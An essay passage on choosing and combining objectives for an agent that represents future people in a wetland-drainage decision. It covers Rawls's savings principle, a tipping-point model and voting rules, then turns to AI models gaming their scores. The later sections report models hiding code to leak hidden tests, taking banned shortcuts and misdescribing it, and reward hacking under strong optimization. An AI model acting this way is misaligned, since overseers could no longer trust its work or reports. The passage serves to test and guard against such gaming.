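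However, some people need more income to reach the same standard of living. Arrow mentions a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year in the early 1970s to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. A whole generation could be in a similar position. If a hotter climate forced each member of generation 3 to spend 30 on cooling and flood repairs, an income of 120 would leave them worse off than people who have 100 today. Adding health to the list covers such cases, but then the agent must decide how much income makes up for poor health. Arrow argues that setting these weights is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare directly.

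A wetland is not a primary good either. If income is the only item on the list that the plans affect, "drain and invest" scores higher than "keep" in generations 2 and 3, whether or not people in those generations love herons. If the council adds access to nature to the list, it has to choose a weight for it, and that weight plays the same role as the wetland's shadow price. Primary goods are more useful for describing what the accumulation stage should achieve, because an agent can check whether everyone has a vote, a fair trial and a decent school without guessing what people will do with them.

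### Whether the principle escapes the non-identity problem

Like the wealth test, the savings schedule applies no matter who belongs to generation 3. Picchio sets the non-identity problem aside, but it is hard to ignore under Rawls's later rule, which depends on what people would want earlier generations to have saved. If generation 1 had saved more, many members of generation 3 would never have been born, so those who are glad to be alive may not wish it had saved more.

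The parties in the original position don't have this worry, because they know that they exist and are unsure only of when they live. The rule therefore leaves out the fact that causes the problem. The rule still works if the parties stand for whoever occupies a generation, as in Hare's and Kumar's replies, or if the council accepts Parfit's principle Q.

### Who decides that institutions are secure

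The duty to accumulate ends when just institutions are secure. A council that wants to spend will declare them secure too early, while an agent that serves only future people has reason never to do so, because the living must keep saving until then. If the agent also writes the forecasts, it can always cite some threat to the courts as a reason to keep saving.

The facts may not give a clear date for when to stop saving either. Gosseries suggests that a democracy may be more likely to last the richer it is. If so, security is a matter of degree. Suppose each doubling of income halves the chance that democracy collapses within a generation, from 8% to 4% to 2%. Then more saving always makes institutions somewhat safer, and the figures don't show where to stop. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision also determines how much poor people must give up.

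Income alone would be a bad test, because a country can become rich from oil without acquiring independent courts. The council should list the institutions, set a standard for each in advance, and ask an outside body to judge whether the region has met those standards for, say, twenty years. If a court later loses its independence, the duty to accumulate should apply again.

While the question remains open, the agent can look for plans that pass at both of Rawls's stages. "Keep" fails only in the accumulation stage, and only because it adds nothing to the region's wealth. If generation 1 kept the wetland and also saved 10 out of its income of 100, the plan would pass at both stages under any schedule that requires saving 10 or less, whatever price the accountants put on the wetland.

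## Comparing, combining and testing the objectives

The table compares the council's three plans under every objective. Nearly all the figures come from earlier calculations. The last two rows show net saving with the wetland priced at 50, and the final row uses a savings schedule that requires 10.

| Objective and main assumption | Keep | Drain and invest | Drain and spend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
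| Welfare of all three generations, β = 0.5 | 8.06 | 8.31 | 8.42 | Drain and spend |
| Welfare of generations 2 and 3, all plans final | 9.90 | 9.94 | 8.88 | Drain and invest |
| The same, but generation 2 can still drain | 10.03 | 9.94 | 8.88 | Keep |
| Power, 1 wetland goal and 2 that need money | 0.58 | 1.00 | −1.00 at most | Drain and invest |
| Power, 3 wetland goals and 2 that need money | 1.81 | 1.00 | −1.00 at most | Keep |
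| Chance of regret, limit of 10% | 0% | 50% | 100% | Only "keep" passes |
| Total wealth, wetland priced at 50 | 350 | 360 | 300 | The first two pass |
| Total wealth, wetland priced at 68 | 368 | 360 | 300 | Only "keep" passes |
| Floor of 80 hectares | 100 | 0 | 0 | Only "keep" passes |
| Just savings, maintenance stage (Rawls) | 0 | +10 | −50 | The first two pass |
| Just savings, accumulation stage | 0 | +10 | −50 | Only "drain and invest" passes |

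The power scores for "drain and spend" are new. On an income of 80, a member of generation 3 has at most an even chance of affording each of the two goals that need money, so her power is at most log<sub>2</sub>(0.25 + 0.25), or −1.

"Drain and spend" comes first only in the row where generation 1's gain counts and the weight on welfare halves with each generation. In every other row it fails or scores lowest. An agent for future people can therefore oppose it without knowing which of these objectives is right, unless the council adopts Picchio's reading of Rawls, which would let a rich region spend some of its wealth.

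The objectives give different results mainly for "keep" and "drain and invest". The two welfare rows for later generations use the same incomes and odds, and differ only in whether generation 2 can still drain the wetland. The two power rows differ only in how many goals need the wetland. The limit on regret rules out "drain and invest" because it counts how often later people would want the plan reversed, however little they would lose from the plan.

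The price of 50 is based on what living residents would pay, while the price of 68 is based on the probabilities the council assigns to what later people will want. The floor is based on the assumption that nothing can replace the wetland's flood storage, but under the wealth test new roads can make up for its loss. The just-savings rows are based on different assumptions about whether the region's institutions are already secure.

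Agreement between some of these objectives is weak evidence. The price of 68 and the welfare score of 10.03 come from the same forecast, so both lead to a different choice when the chance that later people care falls below about 42%. An agent that reported them as two reasons to keep the wetland would be counting the same forecast twice.

### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

These conflicts also arise outside the wetland case. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of managing an environment that can collapse. In its model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded. In each period, a decision maker puts high or low pressure on it, for example by emitting more or less carbon.

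In the prosperous state, low pressure always yields a payoff *r*<sub>l</sub> and keeps the environment prosperous. High pressure normally yields a larger payoff *r*<sub>h</sub>, but with probability δ the environment collapses and the payoff is zero. In the degraded state, the payoff is always zero. The environment recovers with probability ρ in each period under low pressure and never recovers under high pressure.

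A cautious policy always applies low pressure. A risky policy applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure after a collapse. The value of a state is the average payoff that follows from it, with each period's weight multiplied by γ. The cautious policy is worth *r*<sub>l</sub> in the prosperous state. The risky policy is worth

*r*<sub>h</sub>(1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / *D* in the prosperous state and

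*r*<sub>h</sub>(1 − δ)ργ / *D* in the degraded state,

where *D* = 1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ.

Barfuss and colleagues define three tests:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.
- It is sustainable if every state it eventually visits has a value of at least *r*<sub>min</sub>, a minimum that people choose.
- It is safe if the environment eventually stays prosperous.

The table applies the tests to the risky policy with *r*<sub>h</sub> = 1, *r*<sub>l</sub> = 0.5, ρ = 0.2 and *r*<sub>min</sub> = 0.3, which are among their illustrative settings.

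| δ | γ | Value when prosperous | Value when degraded | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.51 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.35 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.25 | No | No | No |

The risky policy tends to be optimal when collapse is unlikely or the decision maker is short-sighted. It is never safe, and it is sustainable only when collapse is unlikely and the decision maker is far-sighted, because then the prospect of recovery makes even the degraded state acceptable. The cautious policy is always safe, but it is sustainable only if *r*<sub>l</sub> is at least *r*<sub>min</sub>. With an *r*<sub>min</sub> of 0.7, for example, it would be safe but unsustainable.

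Barfuss and colleagues found every combination of the three properties somewhere in the model, so a policy that has one may lack another. The optimal policy can be unsafe even without discounting. For example, with γ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the risky policy is worth 0.6 and the cautious one 0.5. When damage is permanent (ρ = 0), as for a drained wetland, only discounting can make the risky policy optimal in this model, because with γ = 1 that policy is worth nothing in the long run.

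Barfuss and colleagues also varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1. The three tests either all accepted or all rejected a policy in roughly 45% of cases. The most common disagreement was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These results describe the model's range of settings and are weak evidence of how often real decisions have this structure.

They applied the model to real systems by converting rough time scales into yearly probabilities, with an average of *N* years before a change giving a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). The results below use γ = 0.97 and a cautious payoff half as large as the risky one, both within the ranges they tried.

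| System | Years to collapse under high pressure | Years to recover | Risky policy's value when prosperous (cautious: 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, early collapse | 20 | never | 0.38 |
| Climate, late collapse | 50 | never | 0.60 |
| Fisheries | 20 | 50 | 0.49 |
| Farmland | 100 | 300 | 0.77 |

For the climate, optimization switches from the cautious to the risky policy once the expected time to collapse exceeds about 33 years. Barfuss and colleagues assume 30 to 50 years, so a modest change in that estimate could reverse the recommendation. For fisheries, the two policies are nearly tied. For farmland, optimization favours the risky policy, although degraded land is worth only 0.07.

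The model is very simple, with one decision maker, no conflict within a generation, a safe policy that tolerates no risk, and an environment that collapses everywhere at once. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) notes that systems spread over space can instead change in fragments, with healthy and degraded areas side by side. A wetland might dry out this way, so an agent that modelled it as either wet or dry could miss the early losses. But the simple model is enough to show that none of the three tests can replace the others.

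### Adding the scores together

The most obvious way to combine objectives is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. But wealth is in the hundreds and welfare is around 10, so a sum of the raw scores would depend almost entirely on wealth. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) deals with the same problem in agents that are unsure which ethical theory is right, since the theories' rewards have no common scale.

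A drafter could rescale each objective so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. The table rescales welfare with generation 2's choice and total wealth with the wetland priced at 50, and weights them equally. The last column adds a fourth plan, under which the council drains the wetland, sells buildings worth 100 and spends everything. This plan leaves total wealth of 200 and gives both later generations an income of 80.

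| Plan | Welfare, rescaled | Wealth, rescaled | Average | Average with the fourth plan on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.917 | 0.969 |
| Drain and invest | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Drain and spend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.359 |

Adding the fourth plan changes the winner from "drain and invest" to "keep", although the facts about both plans stay the same. The fourth plan is so bad that it stretches the wealth scale, so the gap of 10 between the two leading plans counts for less. A council member could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a plan nobody would vote for.

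Publishing fixed scales in advance prevents this, but choosing a scale then has much the same effect as choosing a weight. A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in one objective make up for any loss in another, so it is a poor way to protect something irreplaceable.

### Setting floors first

Barfuss and colleagues suggest constrained optimization, finding the policy with the highest welfare among those that are safe and sustainable. For the wetland, the agent would discard every plan that breaks the 80-hectare floor or lowers total wealth, then pick the remaining plan with the highest projected welfare.

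Suppose the council can drain up to 20 hectares now and invest the proceeds, and generation 2 can drain whatever remains above the floor. Later people's expected welfare is 9.933 whether the council drains nothing, 10 hectares or 20. The scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, far less than any forecast error. The agent should report a tie, and the council has a reason to drain nothing because it can't undo the draining. If the accountants raise the price to 0.68 a hectare, the wealth test blocks any draining.

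Strict floors are a problem when things must get worse before they get better. *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions* (2026) finds that its best long-run plans often need temporary setbacks on some targets. For example, engineers might have to dry out 30 hectares for two years to repair a sluice that would later keep 110 hectares wet, and a floor of 80 hectares would block the repair. A drafter could allow a breach with a fixed end date if someone other than the agent approves it and can pay for the restoration from money set aside beforehand. Without these conditions, the agent could describe a permanent loss as a temporary one.

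### Limiting harm, then avoiding waste

The limit on regret rules out some plans but doesn't determine which of the rest an agent should choose. Krysiak adds a second step, in which the agent picks the plan least likely to turn out inefficient from those whose chance of regret is at most α, the accepted level. A plan is inefficient if, once people know how things turned out and what later people want, some other plan would have been better for someone and worse for nobody.

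The rule resembles a statistical test, in which the tester caps the probability of a false positive in advance and then makes false negatives as rare as possible. Here, a false positive is approving a harmful plan, and a false negative is rejecting a plan that would have helped everyone.

In Krysiak's numerical example, present people can turn nature into produced capital, but both the productivity of that capital and later people's taste for nature are uncertain. Using up all of nature is acceptable only if α is at least about 33%. If present people use up none of it, there is about a 70% chance that they miss a change everyone would have welcomed. Krysiak concludes that, in this example, weak sustainability is too lenient and strong sustainability is too wasteful.

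He also proves that, under certain assumptions, the rule picks exactly one action for each α, and that a small change in α changes the action only slightly. Mixing two acceptable actions can carry less risk than either alone. If the effects on later welfare follow a bell curve, and present and future people broadly gain from the same things, each chosen action also has the lowest possible variance for its expected benefit, like an efficient portfolio in finance.

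The proofs assume that moderate outcomes are at least as likely as the less likely of the extremes on either side. The wetland case breaks this assumption, because later people value the wetland at either 100 or nothing. Here we assume that the decision is final and that living residents count only their income, which is 100 however the proceeds are invested.

| Hectares drained, proceeds invested | Chance of harming later people | Chance of being inefficient |
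|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

Draining half the wetland is certain to be inefficient, because later people who care about it would have preferred to keep all of it and those who don't would have preferred to drain it all. Krysiak's rule therefore picks "keep" at any α below 50%, with no gradual compromise as α rises. For a final decision, expected welfare instead favoured draining about 65 hectares as a hedge. The two differ because Krysiak's rule depends only on the chance of a mistake, while expected welfare also depends on its size.

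The rule is more useful when the odds are lopsided. If the chance that later people care were 30%, draining everything would carry a 30% chance of harm and a 30% chance of inefficiency, while keeping would carry a 70% chance of inefficiency. Under the rule, the council would then drain if it accepted an α of 30% and keep if it did not. Krysiak acknowledges that choosing α is an ethical decision, but argues that a sliding scale is easier to settle than an all-or-nothing choice between sustainability and efficiency.

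### Letting the objectives vote

Voting avoids the problem of comparing objectives measured in different units, because each objective only has to determine which plans are acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes a method called Nash voting, which determines an agent's actions through a vote aimed at a compromise among several ethical theories.

Suppose five objectives vote on the plans: projected welfare with all plans final, preservation of options, the wealth test at a price of 50, the floor and just savings. The first two only rank plans, so each votes for its top-ranked plan. The other three vote for every plan they accept. In the maintenance stage, "keep" gets four votes, from every objective except projected welfare. "Drain and invest" gets three, from projected welfare, the wealth test and just savings. In the accumulation stage, just savings no longer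 votes for "keep", so the two plans tie at three votes each.

The result also depends on which objectives get a vote. Adding the limit on regret makes the maintenance-stage vote 5 to 3, although that limit depends on the same uncertainty about tastes as preserving options does. Adding power with a single wetland goal, instead of the limit on regret, makes it 4 to 4. The council should therefore give one vote to each group of objectives that shares a forecast, and fix the groups before it sees any plans.

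Voting also leaves out how much is at stake. An objective that scores a plan slightly above the alternatives counts as much as one that scores it as a disaster. A council could give the flood-storage floor a veto, but this turns the vote back into a system that applies floors first.

### Referring disagreements to people

The agent could also act only when its objectives agree and refer everything else to the council. With the five voters above, it would oppose "drain and spend" on its own and refer the choice between "keep" and "drain and invest". The referral should include the assumptions that divide the objectives, such as whether the region's roads could replace flood storage, because a report of disagreement alone would not help the council decide.

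How often this happens depends on the objectives and the cases. In the model of collapse, the three tests disagreed in more than half of the settings, so an agent that combined them might refer many decisions.

Referring a plan to the council is never neutral, because some default applies while people deliberate. If the wetland is left alone in the meantime, later people lose roughly 1 unit of income for each year investment is delayed, assuming the loss builds up evenly and nobody turns out to care about the wetland. If draining goes ahead by default, referral amounts to approval. For irreversible plans, the mandate should make waiting the default and set a deadline for the council's answer.

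There is some evidence that people should keep this part of the job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements of AI ability published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing between objectives for future people is more like scoring philosophical arguments than coding. These findings describe models of late 2026, so they could soon be out of date. Even a model with excellent judgment would lack the council's authority to choose.

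### Finding which assumptions decide the answer

Before giving any agent this work, the council should test the objective by changing one assumption at a time and recording when the decision changes. The table starts from the preferred versions of the objectives, under which "keep" wins or is the only plan to pass. For the population rule, the assumptions are that houses on the drained land make generation 3 larger by 10% under "drain and invest", and that a life at an income of 50 has zero welfare.

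| What changes | Starting value | Value at which the decision changes | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each later generation (β), counting only generations 2 and 3 | 1 | None | "Keep" always wins |
| The same weight, counting all three generations | 1 | Below 0.56 | "Drain and spend" wins |
| Chance that later people care | 50% | Below 42% | "Drain and invest" wins |
| Price of the wetland in the wealth test | 68 | 60 or less | "Drain and invest" passes too |
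| Accepted chance of regret | 10% | 50% or more | "Drain and invest" passes too |
| Population rule | Average welfare | Total welfare | "Drain and invest" wins |

The discount rate, which economists have argued about most, makes no difference when the agent counts only later people. Once generation 2's choice is included, "keep" gives higher expected welfare in both generation 2 and generation 3, so no weighting of the two can reverse the order. Under the total rule, the decision changes once generation 3 is about 8% larger. "Keep" stays ahead under the average rule and with a critical level set at an income of 100.

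Thresholds need the same treatment. In the earlier examples, raising the floor from 80 to 90 hectares ruled out draining 15 hectares, and lowering the income threshold for harm from 85 to 75 allowed "drain and spend".

Testing one assumption at a time can miss combinations that change the result. Under the total rule, with generation 3 the same size under every plan, "keep" stays ahead if the chance that later people care falls from 50% to 46%, or if generation 3 is 5% larger. If both change, "drain and invest" comes out ahead. The council should also test in pairs the assumptions that came closest to changing the result on their own, and treat a recommendation as doubtful if small, believable changes reverse it.

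### Testing whether the agent exploits its score

A sound objective doesn't help if the agent raises its score without achieving it, and current models often try to do this. In June, METR (2026) reported that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

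The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A council that scored its agent on projected welfare could face the same spread and have no skilled reviewer to notice.

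Other tests suggest that the problem is widespread but varies greatly between models. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments that called for honest work but contained planted ways to cheat. The overall score, an average across ten categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

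Telling agents to do their own work or not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and one model scored worse after a reminder. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that smarter agents might find ways around restrictions that surprise their makers.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks, all of them took banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models called this wrong less than half the time. A council also can't assume that better models will be more honest. NIST, the US standards agency, describes research in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks.

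There are signs of improvement. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that tests by the security company Gray Swan found such behaviour in 0.8% of cases for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, lower than on CheatBench, so a model's rate depends heavily on the test.

None of these tests measures how often an agent would game a score about people living sixty years from now. The council can build its own test by copying the CheatBench design. It could run the agent on a practice case, leave the file of wetland prices open to editing, and tell the agent that the accountants set the prices. The agent could read the file, but changing it would count as cheating. Even if the agent passed all 25 of 25 such tests, its true rate of cheating in similar situations could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Phan and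 colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

An agent that learns by trial and error should practise in a simulation, since the damage from one bad experiment on the real wetland would be permanent. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) points out that AI safety and environmental management share the problem of how to explore without triggering a catastrophe.

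### Measuring from outside and limiting the search

Outsiders should measure what the proxy is supposed to represent. For the wetland, the independent engineers' surveys cover flood storage. Ecologists hired by the council could also count the animals that breed there, and auditors could check whether the proceeds of any draining went into useful investments. The agent should not choose where or when these checks happen, see the results in advance or write the summary.

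The outsiders also need the right to publish. METR had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. In the June evaluation, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. If a company supplies the council's agent, the contract should let the assessors publish any evidence that bears on later people's interests.

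Limiting how hard the agent searches for a high score gives some protection when the measurements are imperfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under broad conditions, stronger optimization of a proxy can help up to a point, called the hacking threshold, and then makes the true result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, while a suitably limited agent can still improve on the present. Although the proof covers only a mathematical model, it supports a modest search over an exhaustive one.

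With quantilization, the agent aims to do fairly well rather than as well as possible. In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans, picking at random from the top ten instead of taking the first cuts the average overstatement from about 0.25 to about 0.17. If a plan ranks first only because it exploits a flaw, the agent picks it one time in ten instead of every time. One time in ten is still too often for a plan that would destroy the wetland, so the council should remove irreversible plans from the list first, as with soft maximization.

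*MONA* (2025) observes that choosing how tightly to limit the search is hard, especially if nobody can detect the gaming. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends basing a stopping rule on a protected source of evidence about quality. Suppose the agent scores its own plan 9.95 after ten revisions, 10.05 after twenty, 10.15 after thirty and 10.25 after forty. Independent reviewers, who see only the plans, give them 9.94, 9.99, 9.97 and 9.90. The council should take the plan from the twentieth revision, which the reviewers scored highest. It should hide the reviewers' scores from the agent, which could otherwise learn to satisfy the reviewers as well.

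*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that easing the pressure on an unreliable signal does not repair it, so limiting the agent's search won't fix a bad measure. If the score counts shallow, lifeless water as wetland, an agent that tries only moderately hard will still tend to prefer it. The council has to change the measure, for instance by banning any plan that lowers the water's depth, and then repeat the tests. It should also repeat them whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, because cheating rates differ so much between models.
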